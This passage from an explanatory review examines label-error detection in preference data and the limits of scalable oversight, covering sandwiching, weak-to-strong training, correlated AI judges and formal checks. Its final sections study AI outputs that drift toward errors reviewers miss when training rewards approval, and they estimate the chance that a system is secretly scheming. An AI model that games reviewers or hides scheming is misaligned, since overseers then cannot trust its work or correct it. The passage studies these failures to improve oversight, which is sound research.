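of them. With only 100 random items, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 21%. The top 100 therefore hold between 1.5% and 4.4% of the errors. Most of this shortfall comes from the length of the list, since even a perfect list of 100 could hold only about 5% of 1,950 errors. A longer list would contain more, but Min and colleagues did not check one, so its precision is unknown.

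In the other random sample, the checkers judged 33 of 100 labels wrong, which complicates the estimate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between two samples less than once in 500 tries. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in error rates, because the samples came from different parts of the dataset. The part used for flattery has answers from models with more training on human feedback, and those answers may be harder to tell apart.

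The checkers' own judgement probably also affected the count of wrong labels. A verdict of "wrong" means only that they preferred the other answer, so their independent mistakes can push the count above the true error rate. The checkers and the original labellers also followed the same basic instruction, to choose the most helpful and honest answer, and any mistakes they shared would have counted as correct labels.

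*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) used a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels and estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are unreliable, which is between the rates in the two samples. At that rate, the 47 errors among the length flags would be 1.3% of all wrong labels. The exact percentage is uncertain, but at any plausible error rate, the great majority of wrong labels are outside the top 100.

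### Why recall on planted errors may not carry over

The 80% recall can't fill this gap, because Min and colleagues measured it on length errors they had planted in a random fifth of the pairs. They left the other pairs alone, so the training data still contained plenty of evidence against the bias. Real labellers probably favour the longer answer most often when the two answers are hard to compare or the subject is unfamiliar. Such errors would cluster on certain kinds of prompt, where there would be less evidence against them. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) notes that real wrong labels usually lie closer to the boundary between classes than planted ones, which makes them harder to detect.

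*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) measured the difference on photographs. The researchers had each detector flag exactly as many items as there were wrong labels, then calculated the share of errors it missed. The most reliable detector needs no trusted set. It averages a network's predictions during training and flags an item when another class looks much more likely than the item's label.

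| Photographs | Source of the errors | Labels wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Planted at random | 20% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Planted at random | 50% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | People, combined labels | 9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | People, worst labels | 40% | 12.6% |
| Clothing | Real | 38% | 28.4% |
| Food | Real | 19% | 35.1% |

The clothing and food photographs differ from CIFAR-10, so the fairest comparison is within CIFAR-10, where the images and the network were the same. When human error made 40% of the labels wrong, the detector missed about twice the share of errors that it missed at either planted rate. Planted errors can also be hard to detect. On a version of the photographs with 100 classes, the same detector missed 9.5% of errors planted at random but 17.7% when each class was mistaken for one particular other class.

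The pattern of the errors can matter even more than this. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) planted several kinds of error in records of which crops grow where. Scattered errors were 2.5 to 5 times as common among the flagged records as chance would predict. When the corruption affected a whole dataset, the flags did no better than chance, and a developer who had tested only scattered errors would have had no warning.

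The document labels in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* allow a similar calculation for real errors. The best published model disagrees with 1.2% of the test labels, yet about 10.5% of labels in the whole dataset are wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, the model repeats at least about 89% of the wrong labels, so flagging every document where it disagrees with the label would find at most about 11% of the errors.

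There is one small test of influence scores on preference labels without planted errors or a targeted trusted set. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and drew 100 trusted pairs at random. Deleting the worst-scoring 10% of training pairs raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, the largest gain at any level of deletion. With 1,000 test pairs, that gain was not statistically significant. Their model was much smaller than the one Min and colleagues used, and they removed the original posts from the data, so a test with a larger model and the posts included might find a larger effect. Still, the gain was much smaller than the 14-point gain on short answers, and random trusted pairs are what a developer would have without a particular bias in mind.

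Checking only the errors that detectors propose does not show how many they miss. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) compares two detectors on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. People reviewed an earlier detector's suggestions and confirmed 228 label errors, then confirmed another 231 that a new detector had found. Measured against only the first list, the earlier detector would have had perfect recall, even though it had found fewer than half of the 459 errors now known, and both detectors may have missed others.

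### Checking items that nobody flagged

Estimating recall on real errors requires a random sample that includes unflagged items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for searches such as finding the relevant documents in a lawsuit. Reviewing only the documents that a search returned, however many there are, gives no useful limit on how many relevant ones it missed. The same argument applies to flagged labels, with wrong labels in place of relevant documents.

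Any valid method of establishing that fewer than $m$ errors remain among $N_0$ unflagged items requires checking on the order of $N_0/m$ of them, even if every flagged item has already been checked and the rest are chosen cleverly. Simple random sampling comes within a constant factor of this minimum. In the preference data, 14,900 items remain after the top 100. If an expert checks about 45 of them at random and all are correct, the expert can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 errors remain. To be equally confident that fewer than 100 remain, the expert must check about 450 and find them all correct.

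In practice, the sample will usually contain some errors, which give an estimate of recall. Suppose an expert checks all 5,500 flags from the length detector and finds 787 wrong labels. If recall is 80%, about 2% of the 9,500 unflagged labels are wrong, and a random 100 should contain about two errors. If recall is only 40%, about 12% are wrong, and the sample should contain about twelve. Treating six or more errors as a sign of low recall would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time in either case. So 100 checks beyond the 5,500 can expose a detector that did well on planted errors but poorly on real ones.

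A precise estimate of the error rate requires more checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audited 30,908 ImageNet photographs, of which 8.09% had wrong labels. Its two sampling methods typically needed about 1,400 and 1,500 checks to estimate this rate to within two percentage points. A simple random sample of fixed size would need about 750 by the usual approximation. The additional checks are needed largely because the methods' guarantee holds whenever the auditor decides to stop, even if the auditor looks at the results along the way. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead require developers to finalize the flagging rule before they see the labels from the check.

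In the job postings that Farahat audited, 69% of the remote jobs that the language model missed were in the 40% of the data where remote work was most common. A random check of unflagged postings would mostly find misses from that part of the data and would reveal much less about misses where remote jobs were rare.

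## Limits on supervising AI systems whose work experts cannot fully check

All of these checks need someone who can tell whether a label is right, and such people become harder to find as AI systems take on more difficult work. Someone judging a summary of a long book may not have time to read the book, and someone reviewing a technical argument may miss a false step. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided.

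One plan is to collect many labels from non-experts or weaker models, then use a few expert labels to find and correct errors in them. Researchers can test such plans by "sandwiching". They choose tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, let the non-experts supervise a model with whatever help the plan provides, and check the result against the experts' answers.

### An expert with 432 labels and a non-expert with 8,218

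Min and colleagues tried a version of this plan with two simulated labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. They used answers from HelpSteer2, where people had scored each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeller computes a weighted sum of the four scores and prefers the answer with the higher total. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she values correctness most and marks answers down for verbosity. Bob uses different weights, and the researchers tried five sets of them. Alice labels 432 pairs of answers and Bob labels 8,218.

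They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each of his pairs by its influence on the model's loss on Alice's pairs. They then used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to find the weights that best separated Bob's helpful pairs from his harmful ones, and these became his new weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice on the 8,218 pairs rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%. The cosine similarity between Bob's and Alice's weights, which is 1 when two labellers have identical priorities, rose by 0.45. Two methods based on distance to Alice's pairs made all three measures worse. The gain in reward-model accuracy could be chance, because it comes from a single run and accuracy on 432 pairs has a standard error of about two percentage points.

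About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough to correct Bob's weights. Multiplying all four weights by the same positive number does not change his preferences, so three numbers fully describe his strategy. His mistakes all follow one pattern, as do those caused by the planted length and flattery biases.

This simplicity comes from assuming that Alice and Bob give every answer the same four scores and differ only in how they weigh them. Suppose that answer A contains a subtle false step and deserves 1 for correctness, but Bob gives it 4. He correctly gives answer B 3, and the answers are equal in every other respect. Alice scores both answers correctly and prefers B, but Bob prefers A for any positive weight on correctness, so no sensible change of weights can fix his label. If the false step also fools Alice, she prefers A too, and comparing their labels does not reveal the mistake.

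Min and colleagues acknowledge that real experts and non-experts may score the same quality differently. They also note that a real person would probably not change their habits by studying thousands of influence scores.

### Why coverage and shared bias fail together

A carefully verified trusted set leaves out the hardest tasks because experts cannot judge them. If experts label those tasks anyway, whatever misled the main annotators, such as a fluent explanation or a widely believed claim, is likely to mislead the experts too. The coverage limit and the shared-bias limit therefore tend to affect the same tasks.

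The push $p - s$ from the section on shared biases can show the combined effect. Suppose that every trusted item is a flawed answer that labellers should reject. At difficulty $h$, let $c_h$ be the share of trusted items, and let $p_h$ and $s_h$ be the rates at which the model and the experts accept flawed answers. If the model treats each level of difficulty separately, the average trusted loss pushes it to accept fewer flawed answers at that level with strength

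$$c_h\,(p_h - s_h)$$

Some invented figures illustrate this:

| Difficulty | Share of trusted items | Model accepts | Experts accept | Strength of the push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 80% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.200 |
| Moderate | 18% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| Hard | 2% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.002 |

The model accepts flawed answers three times as often on hard tasks as on easy ones, but the corrective signal is a hundred times weaker on hard tasks. Raising the share of hard trusted items from 2% to 20% would increase that signal to only 0.02.

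The obvious remedy for each limit makes the other worse. Including more trusted items from hard tasks improves coverage, but their labels are more likely to contain shared mistakes. Keeping only items that experts are sure about reduces these mistakes but removes the hard tasks.

This argument depends on the empirical claims that expert labels are worse on hard tasks and that correct labels on easier tasks do little to fix a model's behaviour on hard ones.

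### Expert answers to hard questions

Benchmarks, the test sets used to compare AI models, provide some evidence on the first claim, because experts write many of the answer keys and other experts can recheck them. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions, 17 groups reviewed a mix of 20 hard and 20 easy questions. The hard questions were those that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly, and the easy ones were questions that every model had answered correctly. The groups recommended revising or removing 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. Reviewers voted to keep a question unchanged 36% of the time for hard questions and 78% of the time for easy ones.

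The gap is large, but the selection of questions probably exaggerates it. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly lose the point, which makes an easy question look hard.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for part of their audit. They had physicists check all 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter theory, whatever the models had answered, and found faults in 30. They also found faults in 21 of the 56 questions they checked in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. Of 100 questions from an undergraduate collection, they checked only the 22 that one model had repeatedly failed, and found 18 of those faulty.

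Many of these faults were missing assumptions or unclear wording, so not all of them mean that an expert got the physics wrong. Undergraduate exercises have also had more readers to catch mistakes. The audits therefore support the claim that expert labels on hard, new questions are often unreliable, but they do not show how much of this is due to difficulty alone. They also show that other experts can often find the faults when they look again.

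### Training on easy tasks

The second claim concerns easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a model on tasks that people can check and relying on it to do well on tasks that they cannot. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got less encouraging results. They estimated each question's difficulty $\beta$ from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

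$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability. A model has an even chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Researchers sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models usually improved most on neighbouring levels. The improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps the models sometimes did worse than before training.

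The models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained on small sets of questions, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn to harder questions. Kordi and colleagues also found that human ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to which questions the models found hard. Some questions that experts can easily judge are therefore hard for models, and a trusted set may cover more of the range of difficulty for models than for experts. But developers cannot use their own sense of difficulty to predict how far the training will generalize.

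A harder test adds something that could mislead both the model and its supervisors. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use labels from an easy task or no labels. Several of these methods train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. They trained one probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, then tested whether it could recognise correct solutions to school maths problems.

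Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions at random. On political statements, nearly all of them tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth, even when the researchers asked about truth in the prompt. The methods also tended to assign about as much confidence to statements of political values as to maths solutions with definite answers.

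Labels from the easy task did help in one test, which involved recognising malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUC of 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. No method without labels exceeded 0.75. Canavan and colleagues could measure these differences because they had the correct answers. On a task that nobody can check, the successful and unsuccessful probes might look equally good.

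### Training on weak labels

Another approach trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and relies on the strong model to outperform that supervisor. It often does, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The weaker supervisors started with higher average accuracy than the strong models (79.2% against 75.1%) because they had already been trained on the tasks. After training on the supervisors' labels, the strong models reached 82.5%. Training on correct labels would have taken them to 86.3%, so the weak labels closed almost half the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and that level.

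The strong models also avoided many of their supervisors' mistakes. On questions that a supervisor got wrong but the strong model could have learned to answer from correct labels, the strong model was right 71.9% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student model inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A large model can represent systematic errors more easily than scattered ones, so it is most likely to inherit the systematic errors.

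Choosing which weak labels to use can reduce the damage. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a student trained using a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher performs almost as well as one trained on correct labels. It also notes that confidently wrong labels can destabilise the student when the new tasks differ from the old ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the items it is most confident about. This may leave consistent mistakes in place, because the student is usually confident about them.

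### AI labellers that make the same mistakes

Developers who run out of experts can ask other AI models to label or judge the work. This adds information only if the models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if their mistakes were unrelated. The full version uses the models' probabilities for every option. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would choose the same answer about 65% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually do so 80% of the time, the score is 0.42.

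In the weak-to-strong tests, the strong model gained less when its mistakes were more similar to its supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation fell to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. Nine models also judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

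Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. A majority vote does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

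Wrong answer keys may explain part of these results. If a key is wrong, capable models that all give the correct answer appear to share a mistake, and this happens more often as models improve. Forecasts of real events avoid this problem because they are scored against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

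If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.77$, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise this above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much as 2.1 independent people.

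Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain most of the shared error. The main problem with AI labellers may instead be that developers choose the most capable models for the hardest work, and those models make the most similar mistakes.

### Checks that depend less on judgement

Experts may still be able to verify work they could not have produced. Checking that a number satisfies an equation can take seconds even when finding it took weeks. Mathematical proofs allow a stronger check. Software such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an error would not get through just because it persuaded a reader. People then need to confirm only that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. AI agents have used this method on famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes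 Millennium Prize problem.

Experts can also divide a question that none of them could answer alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) asks specialists to rule out answers from their own field, much as annotators gave "not a truck" labels to photographs in the CAVA experiment. Suppose each question has $K$ options and the specialists' ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If an AI system chooses the ruled-out option on a share $q$ of questions, its accuracy is

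$$1 - (K-1)\,q$$

With four options and $q = 10\%$, the system is right 70% of the time, even though nobody has identified a correct answer. But specialists may be able to rule out only the obviously wrong options, which a capable system will rarely choose. At $q = 2\%$, the formula would then give 94% accuracy, though the system might still often choose the subtler wrong options.

AI models can also help experts find errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in many models' answers to select fifty suspicious questions from a benchmark for expert review. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this led the expert to 16 faulty questions that earlier revisions had missed. Some answer keys treated percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year, a mistake the expert could easily recognise once the method had flagged the question.

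For *TheoPhysEval*, Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research-level calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would take a leading expert about a day or less. The answers were mostly hard-to-guess numbers, so the researchers could grade them automatically. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average.

The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they learned that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors, and the model's answers matched the corrected solutions. If developers had used the original solutions as a trusted set, they would have trained the model away from correct answers. The errors were found because the specialists could recheck their calculations once they knew about the disagreement.

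This is good evidence that a capable model can improve expert labels on hard tasks, which the table of invented figures does not account for. The evidence is strongest for mistakes that the model and the expert do not share, because only disagreements prompted a second look. An error shared by both solutions would have counted as a success. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Astra missed one problem, and none of the other four AI agents solved it.

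AI judges also miss errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers. A human annotator judged 41% of the sampled labels to be wrong, and the AI judges missed about a third of those. The AI judges could reduce the human work considerably, but a dataset they approved would still contain many wrong labels.

Experiments and later outcomes can settle questions on which experts and AI models are both wrong, as events did for the three forecasting models. They work best when the result arrives soon, a failed attempt does little harm, and people agree on what counts as success.

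### Tasks without such checks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success, while fuzzy tasks do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. On others, people make systematic errors of judgement, and neither expert labels nor the checks above are reliable for these tasks.

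The paper discusses research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and describes three such tasks:

- deciding whether a test result says anything about how a system will behave in situations too dangerous to try;
- combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw;
- choosing which lines of research deserve more effort.

Other fields have similar tasks. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must choose a good question and turn it into a calculation before there is an answer to check. In their experience, AI agents still needed human direction for these steps, though the researchers had no way to measure that need.

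Training can make errors on such tasks harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers reward work that reviewers approve, the errors that remain will be those that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose that 100 of a model's first 1,000 outputs are wrong. Half of these contain a kind of error that experts catch 90% of the time, and half a kind that they catch 10% of the time. If each new batch resembles the outputs that experts approved in the batch before, the numbers change as follows:

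| Batch of 1,000 outputs | Wrong | Caught by experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 44 | 5 |

The number of errors that experts catch falls by 90%, but the actual number of errors falls by only 56%. By the third batch, nearly all the errors are of a kind that experts usually miss, and a trusted set labelled by the same experts would leave most of them undetected too.

Breaking a fuzzy task into smaller ones can help if experts judge the parts better than the whole. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until they narrow the dispute to one step that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such methods are ready for safety assessments, because some of the parts will still require difficult judgement and somebody has to combine the results.

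Suppose ten papers each conclude that an AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a goal. Before reading them, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and therefore provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Experts could verify every calculation in the papers without noticing the assumption. Developers also cannot wait to learn from the outcome, because they need the assessment to decide whether the system is safe to deploy.
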